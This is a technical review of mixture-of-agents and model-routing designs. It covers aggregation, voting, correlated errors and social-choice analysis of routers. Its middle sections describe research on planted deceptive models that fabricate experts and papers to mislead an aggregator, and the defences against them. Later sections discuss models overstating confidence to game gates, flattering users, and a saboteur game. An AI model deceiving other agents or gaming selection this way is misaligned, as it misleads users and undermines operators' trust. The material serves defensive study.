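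An aggregator can also ignore drafts. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that played the cooperative card game Hanabi with five models in different roles and an aggregator that chose the move. With one set of prompts, the aggregator often followed the analyst model and ignored another model that gave only generic information. The system still scored 1.1 points higher in five-player games than taking the best of five samples did.

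The choice of aggregator strongly affects the score. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which gave each aggregator drafts from the same six models, Qwen1.5-110B scored 61.3 percent and dbrx scored 41.5 percent. WizardLM was the strongest model on its own, but it scored 52.9 percent as an aggregator, hardly better than it did without any drafts.

### Six models, or one model six times

Wang and colleagues thought it important that the drafts came from different models. Answers written from six drafts by six different models scored 61.3 percent, while answers written from six drafts by a single model scored 56.7 percent.

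Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *LLMRouterBench*, reached the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, using the same benchmark, aggregator and six models. They drew all six drafts from WizardLM and scored 65.7 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for the mixture. This design, which they call Self-MoA, needs seven runs and does about as well as Wang and colleagues' system, which needs thirteen.

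Li and colleagues suspected that the earlier paper, which doesn't name its single proposer, had used a weaker model. The earlier paper's figures support this. They include a score for each model as a proposer, and Qwen1.5-110B's score of 56.7 percent is the same as the single-model system's. WizardLM's is 63.8 percent, higher than the six-model mixture's 61.3 percent. The 2024 results therefore already showed the advantage of sampling the best proposer repeatedly.

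Their explanation is that a mixture lets in worse drafts. On its own, WizardLM scored 53.1 percent in their table, while the six models averaged 37.3. To test this on questions with definite answers, they took three small models that were best at general knowledge, code and mathematics respectively, and tried 13 different mixes of six drafts. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | General knowledge (MMLU) | Code (CRUX) | Mathematics (MATH) |
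|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the task, one run | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixes on that task | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Repeated drafts from the best model, general model as aggregator | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Repeated drafts from the best model, which also aggregates | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

On code and mathematics, every mix of models did worse than a single run of the model best suited to the task. Even combining repeated drafts from the best mathematics model barely improved the results on mathematics.

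These comparisons assume that the operator knows which kind of question is coming. When Li and colleagues dropped this assumption and used one fixed set of proposers for all three tasks, two of the mixes beat six drafts from the coding model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, and the better mix averaged 60.0 percent. On the same questions, a router that recognised the task, looked up the right model in a table and ran it once would average 61.7 percent, with about a seventh as many runs.

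They also estimated how much quality and diversity each contribute, by fitting a line to about 70 sets of proposers per task:

accuracy = α × quality + β × diversity + γ

Quality is the proposers' average accuracy on their own, and diversity is roughly the number of effectively different drafts among the six. Raising quality by one standard deviation went with an increase of 2.6 points on general knowledge, 4.5 on code and 4.7 on mathematics. The same increase in diversity went with 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 points. Quality helps more, but how much more depends on the pool. These specialists were poor at each other's tasks (the mathematics model got only 28 percent on code), so quality could vary widely. Among models of similar ability, diversity should count for more.

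One of their later tests supports this. An aggregator first combined 30 drafts from one model on general knowledge. Adding a second model of about equal accuracy then raised the score by around 2 percent, while adding one that was 5 percent weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 percent.

Ann and colleagues' results weakly support Wang and colleagues'. Using different models instead of one raised scores by 0.188 on a scale from 0 to 1, but nearly all of this gain came from one mathematical problem, on which GPT-4o gave the same good answer every time and the other models did badly. Without that problem, the gain was 0.014, which could easily be due to chance.

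### Voting, ranking or writing a new answer

An operator with several drafts can take a majority vote, or have a judge rank the drafts and return the best one, instead of having an aggregator rewrite them. Both methods are older than aggregation.

| | Majority vote | Ranking | Aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | The most common answer | One draft, unchanged | A new text |
| One correct draft, the rest wrong in the same way | It loses | It wins if the judge recognises it | It may prevail if the aggregator recognises it |
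| All drafts wrong | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Usually wrong, unless the aggregator knows better |
| Suitable questions | Those with short answers that can match exactly | Any | Any |

*LLM-Blender* (2023) combined ranking and rewriting before mixture of agents existed. It ranked drafts by comparing them in pairs, then used a small trained model to fuse the top few, because a ranker alone can never return anything better than the best draft. Wang and colleagues found that their aggregator clearly beat the same model used as a ranker.

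Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, found the reverse. They gave teams of three models 42 tasks, from debugging to poetry, and compared each team's output with a single answer from Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 therefore means that the team did no better than Opus alone. The mixed team was Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| System | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
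|---|---|---|
| Mixed team, judges pick the best draft | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three Opus drafts, judges pick the best | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Mixed team, its members vote on the best draft | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Mixed team, Claude Sonnet writes a new answer | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The second column is more trustworthy because the original judges had also picked the drafts, which inflates the first figure. Picking still wins in the second column, and rewriting still loses to Opus alone. That column leaves out a third independent judge that called almost every comparison a tie.

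The comparison was uneven, however, because three judges did the picking while a single model did the rewriting. That model was Sonnet, a smaller model from the same family as Opus, and Wang and colleagues' results show how much a weak aggregator can hurt the final answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence against having a lesser model rewrite the work of better ones, but weaker evidence against rewriting in general.

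Maryanskyy and colleagues offer a simple condition for when a mixed team is worth having. Suppose the team's drafts average 60 marks out of 100, the best of each set of drafts averages 80, and the operator's best single model averages 70. A judge who picks at random gets 60 and a perfect one gets 80. To beat the single model, the judge has to close this share of the gap:

(70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5

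Below that threshold, diversity hurts. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that Li and colleagues' aggregator fell below the threshold and that Wang and colleagues' extra layers lifted theirs above it. The hypothesis fits poorly, because Li and colleagues' mixture still beat all six of its members and the choice of proposer already explains most of the disagreement. The condition also treats repeated drafts from one model as interchangeable, yet Li and colleagues raised a Gemma model's AlpacaEval score from 76.7 to 78.5 percent by having it combine four of its own drafts.

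A model can also be trained to combine drafts. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model as an aggregator, including on problems where the most common answer was wrong. On four mathematics contests, the trained model beat both majority voting and the same model without this training by three to seven points.

Other researchers work on choosing which models write the drafts. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) likens the standard design to an expert layer that runs all its experts, and adds a trained router that picks a few models before each step of reasoning. *CERA-MoA* (2026) trains the router and the models together. It sends each training question to the models already competent at it, so they specialise, much as the experts did in the competitive training of 1991.

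### Errors that the drafts share

Combining repeated drafts from one model can cancel out its random errors, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Adding a second model helps with that mistake only if the second model doesn't make it too.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both kinds of error on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Repeated estimates from one model scattered almost independently around that model's own average for the question. But the averages of different models tended to be wrong in the same direction. Across 105 pairs of models, these errors had a correlation of 0.827, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme questions. The correlation was no higher between models from the same family than between models from different families, and faults in the answer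 key explained little of it.

If n models have errors of the same typical size and every pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the models' errors were independent, 15 models would cut the error by 74 percent. When the errors have a correlation of 0.65, three models cut it by 12 percent, 15 cut it by 18 percent, and no number of models cuts it by more than 19 percent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar limit holds for the probability of a wrong answer, so its method picks models partly for how little their errors overlap with those of the models already chosen.

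Voting has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5 percent right and a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The vote also did poorly because it gave the weakest models as much weight as the best one.

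An aggregator may well repeat a mistake that all the drafts make, because it has probably learned from much the same text as the proposers, though it could in principle correct the mistake. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested mixed model families in systems that wrote code, screened job applicants and reviewed papers. The mixed systems still amplified particular security flaws, passed on bias in hiring and widened the differences in scores between academic disciplines.

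An operator can estimate the possible gain before deploying a mixture of agents by running the candidate proposers on questions with known answers. Suppose the best model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and another model's draft is right on only 20 of those. Always picking the best draft could then fix at most 20 answers, and an aggregator could fix more only by supplying something that no draft contained. The aggregator could also give wrong answers to some of the 900 questions that the best model got right.

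## What one deceptive model does to a mixture of agents

A mixture of agents may include models from several companies, and one of them may mislead on purpose, for example because an attacker tampered with it or because its owner profits from a wrong answer. Wolf and colleagues planted such models in their 3-3-1 system and measured the damage on two tasks.

The first task has 500 hard reading-comprehension questions, each with four options, on passages of about 5,000 tokens. The aggregator gets the question and the options but not the passage, so it relies on the three second-layer drafts. The six models in the first two layers have the passage. The researchers also tell the honest models which option is correct, and these models give hints and explanations without naming it. Accuracy therefore measures how much correct information reaches the aggregator, rather than how well the models read.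 Without the drafts, the usual aggregator, Llama 3.1 70B, gets 46.2 percent right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

There are two kinds of deceptive model. A promoter argues for a wrong option that its instructions mark as correct, with nothing to indicate that the option is wrong. An opposer also argues against the correct option and is allowed to depart from the passage.

The second task is AlpacaEval's 805 open questions, scored by the same length-adjusted win rate as in the original tests of the design. Here the deceptive model argues that the other drafts are wrong, and it may invent evidence. When a user asked what soil suits a cactus, the honest models recommended a fast-draining mix. The deceptive model recommended clay and silt, and cited an expert and several papers that it had made up. The aggregator called the matter "a topic of ongoing debate" and suggested a compromise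 mix with some clay.

### One deceiver among six models

These are the accuracies on the reading task with one deceiver in the second layer. In the split setting, each model gets only part of the passage.

| Passage | Aggregator | All honest | One promoter | One opposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Llama 8B | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| Whole | Llama 70B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Whole | Llama 405B | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |
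| Split | Llama 70B | 97.2% | 93.2% | 80.2% |
| Split, and the deceiver ignores earlier drafts | Mixtral 8x22B | 92.8% | 70.2% | 44.3% |

The bottom row is the worst case the researchers found for a single deceiver. (Elsewhere the paper gives 97.2 percent for an honest Mixtral system with a split passage.) Mixtral scores 37.9 percent with no passage and no drafts, so one bad draft out of three removed most of the benefit of the other two. Mixtral chose the deceiver's option on about half of the questions. But this row combines a split passage, an easily misled aggregator and a deceiver that uses nothing from the honest drafts. With the whole passage and the 70B aggregator, an opposer lowered the score by 9.6 points and a promoter lowered it by 1.

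On the open questions, the mixture's length-adjusted win rate fell from 49.2 to 37.9 percent when a Llama 405B model in the second layer became deceptive. The 70B aggregator scores 38.1 percent by itself, so the mixture's seven model runs did about as well as one run of the aggregator. The 0.2-point difference is well within the margin of error, and it depends on the adjustment for length. Without that adjustment, the compromised mixture won 48.1 percent of the time and the aggregator alone won 39.1 percent.

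### Size, strength and position

A larger aggregator reduces the damage up to a point. On the reading task with the whole passage, one opposer lowered the score by 26.4 points with the 8B aggregator, 9.6 with the 70B and 7.2 with the 405B. On the open questions, one deceptive Mixtral model lowered the score by 6.2, 4.5 and 4.5 points respectively, so going from 70B to 405B made no difference.

Wolf and colleagues also conclude that stronger deceivers do more damage, based on tests of three models in the same position. Making the largest model, Llama 405B, deceptive lowered the score by 11.3 points. However, the smallest, Llama 8B, lowered it by 7.0 points, more than the 4.5 points for the mid-sized Mixtral. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of Llama 8B and Mixtral may be due to chance.

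More deceivers do more damage. With the 70B aggregator and the whole passage, three opposers spread over both layers cut accuracy to 39.2 percent, which is lower than the aggregator's accuracy with no drafts. Six opposers cut it to 8.2 percent.

Three opposers lowered accuracy more in the first layer than in the second, even though the aggregator read only second-layer drafts. With the opposers in the first layer, accuracy was 23.2 percent, although every second-layer model was honest and had the right answer. With the opposers in the second layer, accuracy was 64.2 percent. Models repeat some of what they read, so the honest second-layer models passed on false arguments from the first layer, and the deceptive ones repeated some of the truth. When the second-layer opposers ignored the first layer's drafts, accuracy fell to 9.0 percent.

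Counting dishonest models only among those just before the aggregator can therefore misrepresent the risk. An operator who checked only those three models would have approved the system that scored 23.2 percent.

### Four defences

An operator who knew which model was deceptive could fix most of the damage by dropping its draft. In the worst case above, removing the opposer's draft raised accuracy from 44.3 to 89.4 percent, even though the aggregator also lost that model's part of the passage. With the 70B aggregator, the same change raised accuracy from 68.5 to 94.0 percent.

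The four defences try to get this benefit without knowing who is lying. Suppose drafts A and B are honest and C is deceptive.

Voting over subsets is inspired by the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated lotteries with votes. With models A and B and a deceiver C, the aggregator answers the question seven times, from A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC, and the most common answer wins. If A, B and AB always give the right answer and C alone gives the wrong one, only one of AC, BC and ABC has to be right for the correct answer to get four of the seven votes. If each of those three gives C's wrong answer with probability p, independently, the vote is right with probability 1 − p³.

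In the worst case, the aggregator was wrong 55.7 percent of the time. With p at 0.557, the formula gives 83 percent accuracy, but the measured accuracy was 61 percent. One likely reason is that a deceptive model that misleads the aggregator on one subset tends to mislead it on the others too. Another is that A alone may not contain the relevant part of the passage.

Clustering starts with the subset answers from the same seven runs. Software turns each answer into an embedding, sorts the embeddings into two groups by similarity and discards the answers in the smaller group. The aggregator then writes a final answer from the rest. This works for free text, where two answers rarely match word for word.

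A version that uses less compute clusters the three drafts themselves, discards the smaller group and runs the aggregator once on the rest. The last defence also clusters the drafts but gives the aggregator all of them, each labelled with its group.

The recovery rate is the share of the compromised system's wrong answers that a defence corrects. A defence can also make some correct answers wrong, so accuracy rises by less than the recovery rate indicates.

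| Defence | Aggregator runs | Reading accuracy | Recovery rate | Win rate on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 44% | – | 37.9% |
| Vote over subsets | 7 | 61% | 36% | Not applicable |
| Cluster the subset answers | 8 | 80% | 68% | 50.1% |
| Cluster and filter the drafts | 1 | 82% | 72% | 50.2% |
| Tell the aggregator the clusters | 1 | 55% | 33% | Not tested |

On the open questions, both clustering methods brought the system back to the level it reached without a deceptive model. The filter that needs the least compute did as well as the method with eight aggregator runs. This matters because the number of subsets nearly doubles with every extra draft, so six drafts, as in the original mixture of agents, would need 63 runs before the final one. The poor result for the last method suggests that an aggregator can still rely on the odd draft out even when it has information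 about which one it is.

All four defences assume that deceivers are a minority of the models just before the aggregator. If two of the three drafts are deceptive and similar, the filter throws away the honest one. The researchers tested the defences only on a single deceiver in the second layer, so it is unclear how well the defences handle false arguments that honest models have picked up from the first layer. All three drafts may then contain the same false arguments, leaving no outlier to remove.

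The clustering methods also work only if a deceptive draft looks different from the others, as it did here because the deceptive models argued for the opposite of what the other models said. A draft that repeats the honest advice about warfarin and changes only the dose of the recommended painkiller would have nearly the same embedding as the honest drafts. Sorting three distinct drafts into two groups also leaves one by itself, so the filter discards a draft even when all three are honest.

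### How many corrupted members a rule tolerates

In statistics, a rule's breakdown point is the share of corrupted members it tolerates before they can push the result as far off as they like. Suppose five models estimate the length of a bridge as 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 metres. If the last one changes its estimate to a million, the average jumps to about 200,000 metres, while the median, the middle value, stays at 100. Two corrupted models out of five can't move the median outside the range of the honest estimates, but three can put it anywhere. The average's breakdown point is zero, and the median's is just under half.

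Averaging probabilities limits the damage one corrupted model can do, because a probability can't go above one. If two honest models give a harmful answer a probability of 0.01 and a corrupted one gives it 1, an equally weighted linear pool gives it 0.34, while the median is still 0.01. The pooled result is bad, but a member can't move a linear pool by more than its own weight. Under a logarithmic pool, one member can nearly veto an answer by giving it a probability close to zero.

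A majority vote also tolerates the corruption of just under half its members, but only if the honest members agree. If 11 models would have voted 7 to 4 for the right answer, corrupting two of the seven (18 percent of the group) is enough to flip the vote.

One deceptive model does the most harm in a small group. Suppose honest models are each right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, independently of one another. A majority vote of three is right 89.6 percent of the time. If a deceiver that always votes for the wrong answer replaces one of them, the vote is right only when both honest models are right, which happens 64 percent of the time. A single honest model would do better, and this holds for any accuracy p short of perfect, because p² is less than p. With four honest models and one deceiver, the vote is right 82 percent of the time, slightly better than one honest model.

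An aggregator that rewrites drafts has no such guarantee, because a draft's influence on it depends on how persuasive the draft is. In the reading task, the two honest second-layer models had the right answer. If they had been allowed to state it, a plain majority vote would have been right on nearly every question, including those where Mixtral followed the deceptive model.

A rule can also pick the most central draft, much as a median picks the middle number. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) propose such a rule, SecMAS, in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. Given m drafts, of which at most f are malicious, SecMAS scores each draft by adding up its similarity to the m − f − 2 other drafts most like it, and returns the draft with the highest score unchanged. With ten drafts, of which at most two are malicious, each score is based on the six most similar drafts. Even if two malicious drafts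 are identical, each must still resemble five honest drafts to score well.

The rule comes with a proof. If every honest draft has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the right answer, the chosen draft has one of more than 1 − C²ε, where

C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2) ÷ (m − 2f − 1))

For ten drafts and two deceivers, C² is about 10, so honest drafts with a similarity of 0.98 would guarantee a similarity of only about 0.80 for the chosen draft. For three drafts and one deceiver, the number of neighbours and the denominator are both zero, so neither the rule nor the proof applies to a 3-3-1 system, and tolerating one deceiver takes at least four drafts.

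In tests with two malicious members in a group of ten, SecMAS did much better than its guarantee. The members ran on a mixture of models that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. When a manager model summarised the drafts, the attack made the final answer wrong on 61 percent of one set of news tasks, even though the attacker did not know the honest drafts, the manager's model or the method of combining them. With SecMAS, attacks almost never succeeded, including attacks designed against it. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and their reference answers, and the researchers kept only those that Claude Opus 5 confirmed. Strong models probably agree on such tasks, and SecMAS needs that agreement. SecMAS also returns one draft unchanged, so it cannot combine facts from several drafts, which a split passage requires.

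Another approach is to weight members by their track record. In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026), one such method missed 8.7 percent of the cases it should have detected when all ten members were honest, and 64.6 percent when five were corrupted. Because the weights come from past predictions, a member that behaved well at first and deceived later could keep its influence for some time.

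The limit is stricter when members must reach agreement by talking to each other, without a central aggregator. A bad member can then tell different members different things, and classical results require at least 3B + 1 members to withstand B bad ones, so fewer than a third may be bad. Language models don't reliably reach agreement even within this limit. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), groups failed to agree until the researchers added classical filters to their exchanges. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that agreement was unreliable even without bad members, mostly because groups stalled rather than settling on a corrupted value.

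*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) seems to contradict this. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, groups of seven kept working with up to six malicious members. A model that can solve the problem itself doesn't need to trust the others, so the groups probably held up more because answers were easy to check than because they made good decisions together. The classical theory also assumes that members behave predictably and that the number of bad members has a known, fixed limit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that language models meet neither condition.

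### When the honest models are wrong

A filter that discards the draft that disagrees with the others can't distinguish a deceptive draft from the only correct one. For example, if the drafts from two honest models wrongly state that a low dose of ibuprofen is fine with warfarin for a few days, and a third model's draft contains a correct warning against it, the filter removes the warning.

How often the filter removes a correct answer depends on the question. If three honest models are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, then exactly one is wrong on 38.4 percent of questions and exactly one is right on 9.6 percent, so removing the outlier helps four times as often as it hurts. On questions where each model has only a 20 percent chance of being right, the two figures swap, and the outlier it removes is usually the correct answer.

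Such questions are common enough to matter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models did worse than the best of them, so the right answer can lose a vote without a deceptive model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more with each other when they are wrong. An operator who replaces weak members with strong ones gets fewer errors, but the remaining errors are harder to catch by comparing drafts.

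Shared errors also help a deceptive model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that when sources are wrong equally often, a model gives more weight to wrong answers that resemble its own usual mistakes. A deceptive model can therefore mislead the aggregator more easily by promoting a mistake the aggregator was already inclined to make. In a vote, it may only need to support the wrong answer of an honest model.

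Models that are weak but not deceptive can do similar damage. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate between models could lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones, because models often gave up correct answers to agree with their peers. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among three models improved on a simple vote by about one percentage point for two model families, but it also made all three more likely to settle on the same wrong answer. A defence that looks for disagreement cannot detect an error that all the models share.

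*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) treats faulty and malicious members as one class because the other members can't tell them apart. This can be reasonable when the goal is to protect the answer. A monitor described in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) looks for members whose scores deviate from the majority's. It correctly identified malicious members in 81 to 82 percent of cases when the attackers knew how it worked. It also flagged honest members that had been misled and were passing on the error, and isolating them also protected the answer.

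Random faults and deliberate deception call for different designs. *ResMAS* (2026) found that groups withstand random failures better as they gain members and connections. Random errors tend to cancel out when members compare answers, but a deceiver's errors all push in the same direction. Each extra connection also passes the deceiver's output to another member, as the 3-3-1 system's first layer showed.

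### Newer models

The models in the 2025 experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer ones are much harder to talk out of a right answer. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, had models answer 180 questions about short fictional passages, then took the passage away and had another model contradict them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never switched to the wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B switched 54 times and Mistral Large 3 switched 132 times, although Mistral Large 3 also changed 73 answers without being contradicted. With the passage still in view, 12 of the 13 models never switched, even when contradicted by a supposed expert with a citation.

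That resistance disappears when the aggregator has not seen the evidence. In another of their tests, an attacker misled one model, which reported its conclusion to an aggregator that did not have the passage. The five aggregators included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They made no mistakes in 780 trials with an honest report, but were wrong in 94.7 to 98.0 percent of trials with a corrupted one. When the researchers gave them the passage as well, they again made no mistakes in 780 trials.

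An aggregator that sees one report and no source can do little but accept the report, so these figures don't measure how well it would weigh one bad draft against two good ones. They do suggest that much of the damage in the 2025 reading task came from hiding the passage from the aggregator, and a more capable aggregator can't make up for that. In the SecMAS tests, which are closer to a mixture of agents, two agents in ten still misled summarising managers in 2026.

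Replacing an honest member with an honest model from a different family may also help. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) measured how often debate turned a correct first answer into a wrong one on hard mathematics problems. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding a malicious peer from the same family raised this rate from 13.6 to 30.8 percent, and replacing an honest member with a model from another family lowered it to 6.1 percent. For GPT-4.1, the malicious peer barely changed the rate (8.7 and 9.1 percent), and the replacement lowered it to 5.4 percent.

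In nearly all of these studies, the researchers deliberately made the models deceptive. It is less clear how well current models deceive without such careful preparation. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes an informal game in which models took turns as a secret saboteur. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fooled the group, both on their second try. GPT-5.1 forgot to sabotage anything, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

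No later test repeats the 3-3-1 experiments with current models, so the 44.3 and 87.8 percent figures have not been updated. The size of the drop will depend on the models, but an operator can reduce the risk with any model by giving the aggregator the source material. This is easy when the question is about a document. For an open question, such as which soil suits a cactus, the aggregator has to know the answer already or look it up, which makes the drafts less useful.

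## Whether the model that answers is a dictator

A model can badly mislead a group without being its dictator. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), each member of a group ranks some alternatives, and a rule turns the full list of their rankings, called a profile, into one ranking for the group. Member d is a dictator if, for every possible profile and every pair of alternatives x and y, the group prefers x to y whenever d does. The other members can affect the group's ranking only where d is indifferent.

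The definition covers every profile the members could have, not only their actual one. The economist Aanund Hylland pointed out in 1986 that someone who agrees with the group on a single profile may just have been on the winning side of every vote. Similarly, a log in which the system's output matched model 1's answer 10,000 times doesn't show that model 1 is a dictator. An operator would have to change the models' answers and check whether the output still matched model 1's.

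Even a member who wins on every profile that can arise may have no power. The encyclopedia's example is Zelig, who has no preferences except those he adopts from whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that votes by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always outvote the third member, so Zelig meets the definition of a dictator although he only follows. The same would happen if three models voted on yes-or-no questions and model C repeated model B's answer. B and C would both win every vote, but only a change to B would change the result.

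Arrow avoided most such cases by requiring the rule to handle every logically possible profile. If C could also disagree with B, then A and C would sometimes outvote B, and nobody would be a dictator. Considering every possible profile is the better test for component models, because an operator can retrain or replace each one separately.

The definition carries over to probabilities. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 1999), a pool has a dictator if its distribution equals one particular member's, whatever the members believe.

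### One decisive model for each input

Suppose a router uses only the question to choose a model, sending medical questions to model 1 and programming questions to model 2. A user who asks about warfarin and ibuprofen gets model 1's answer regardless of what model 2 would have said, so model 1 is a dictator for that input. Model 2 is likewise a dictator for a question about sorting a list. Neither is a dictator over all inputs, because when they disagree about a question in one model's subject, the user gets that model's answer.

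An input-dependent dictatorship therefore requires much less than a dictatorship, but the member who decides an input must still prevail whatever the others think. Without this condition, the claim would be nearly trivial. Even a majority vote on a yes-or-no question would qualify, because the result always matches some voter's answer, though no voter decides it alone.

A router can still have an ordinary dictator if it sends every request to one model. Bhatti and Vaddina's safety router did this in most of their trials with smaller pools, so in those trials one model gave all the system's answers to the requests they tested.

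All of this assumes that the gate stays fixed. But developers usually train a router on records of how each model answered, so a model that gives poor medical answers may receive fewer medical questions after the next update. Model 2 can't affect today's answer about warfarin, but its past answers helped determine which model gives it.

The economist Amartya Sen studied a similar division of authority in a theorem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He proposed that each person has some private matters on which their own preference should decide what the group prefers. A weak version requires only that at least two people each decide the group's preference between one pair of alternatives. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a presentation of Sen's result also titled after his paper, notes that even this version rules out a dictator. A dictator would also have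 to decide a pair assigned to someone else, even when that person disagreed.

A router gives its models private domains in this formal sense, but it does so because a gate predicts that each model will answer certain inputs well or cheaply. Sen's individuals decide the matters in their domains because those matters are their own business. A model has no such claim to keep its domain if the prediction changes.

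### When the gate reads the answers

Some gates use the models' outputs to choose among them. Suppose two models answer the warfarin question and the system returns the more confident answer. Model 1 answers no with a confidence of 0.80 and model 2 answers yes with 0.70, so the user gets "no". If model 2's confidence had been 0.90, the user would have got "yes". So neither model is a dictator, even for this one question. The user still gets one model's answer, so the logs look like those of a router that uses only the question.

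Such a gate also rewards overstated confidence. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) says that a voter manipulates a voting scheme by misrepresenting their preferences and getting a result they prefer to the one honesty would have given. If model 2's actual confidence is 0.70, it can get its answer returned by reporting 0.90. Model 1 can respond by reporting 0.95. If both keep raising their reported confidence, both end up reporting certainty, and their reports no longer give the gate any information.

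A model can come to exaggerate its confidence without scheming. If a developer trained each model to be selected more often, training could raise its stated confidence whether or not its answers improved. An operator can compare stated confidence with accuracy and discount models that exaggerate, but exaggerating on only a few questions will barely change a model's average gap between the two.

A cascade that relies on the small model's own confidence is close to what Gibbard calls a serial dictatorship, in which a fixed dictator always gets their first choice and a "prime henchman" chooses among any alternatives the dictator ties for first. If a question has two possible answers and the small model's answer stands whenever its confidence is above 0.5, the large model decides only exact ties, so the small model is a dictator.

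If the threshold is raised to 0.8, the small model is no longer a dictator. When it favours "no" with a confidence of 0.65 and the large model answers "yes", the user gets "yes". But the small model could still force its answer by reporting higher confidence, so this cascade can be manipulated, unlike a serial dictatorship. An operator can remove most of this power by having a separate model grade the draft, though the small model may then learn to write drafts that the grader overrates.

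### Drawing a model by lot

Gibbard looked for schemes he called strategy-proof, in which no voter can gain by misrepresenting their preferences. In his setting, voters rank a finite set of alternatives without ties, and the scheme turns their ballots into a probability for each alternative. Voters judge these lotteries by expected utility, the average utility of the alternatives weighted by their probabilities.

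One of his examples is to put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and adopt its first choice. A voter's ballot matters only if it is the one drawn, and an honest ballot then gives the voter the best possible outcome. Nothing voters write changes the chance that their ballot is drawn.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof scheme is a random mixture of schemes, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or chooses between two fixed alternatives. If there are at least three alternatives, and a strategy-proof scheme never chooses one that everybody ranks below some other alternative, then it must be a random dictatorship, which draws a voter with fixed probabilities and adopts that voter's first choice. Gibbard credits this second result to Hugo Sonnenschein.

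Ballots in Gibbard's theorem contain only rankings. Hylland proved in an unpublished paper that letting voters report how strongly they prefer each alternative doesn't allow better schemes. Dutta, Peters and Arunava Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. They require only that an alternative wins for certain if it is everyone's first choice. The theorem assumes at least three alternatives and a single favourite for each voter, and it allows arbitrarily small differences in utility. If every difference has to exceed some minimum, other strategy-proof schemes become possible, but they approach random dictatorship as the minimum shrinks.

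Random dictatorship has a further problem when answers tie for first place. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker version of strategy-proofness. This limit matters in practice because language models may well rate two differently worded answers as equally good.

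If an operator picks one model at random, with probabilities that depend only on the question, no model can gain by misreporting its first choice on that question. This no longer holds if the models' answers affect the probabilities used for later questions. For example, if the operator is more likely to pick models that users rate highly, a model can gain influence by flattering users.

The protection also covers only first choices. Under a linear pool, which Lee and colleagues call equivalent to random dictatorship, a model can make its preferred answer more likely by overstating that answer's probability. In the earlier example with equal weights, the pool gives the good answer 0.50, but it would give 0.65 if model 1 reported 1.00 instead of 0.70.

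Random dictatorship has a serious flaw even when everyone is honest. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 people choosing among 1,001 alternatives. Each person has a different favourite, but they all have the same second choice. That second choice may be an excellent compromise, but a random dictatorship never selects it. Gibbard calls drawing a ballot from a hat an unattractive scheme. He also proves that an ordinary dictatorship is the only strategy-proof scheme that never gives voters one lottery when they would all prefer another.

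### Testing the designs

Applied to the systems described so far, with the gate held fixed, the definition gives these results:

| Design | Does one component decide a given input, whatever the others' views? | Does the same component decide every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-one gating that reads only the input | Yes | Only if the gate always picks it |
| Top-one gating on reported confidence | No, since another component can claim more | No |
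| Linear pool | No, if two or more weights are positive | No |
| Logarithmic pool | No, though any component with positive weight can nearly veto an outcome | No |
| Sparse expert layers | No, since experts supply parts of an answer | No |
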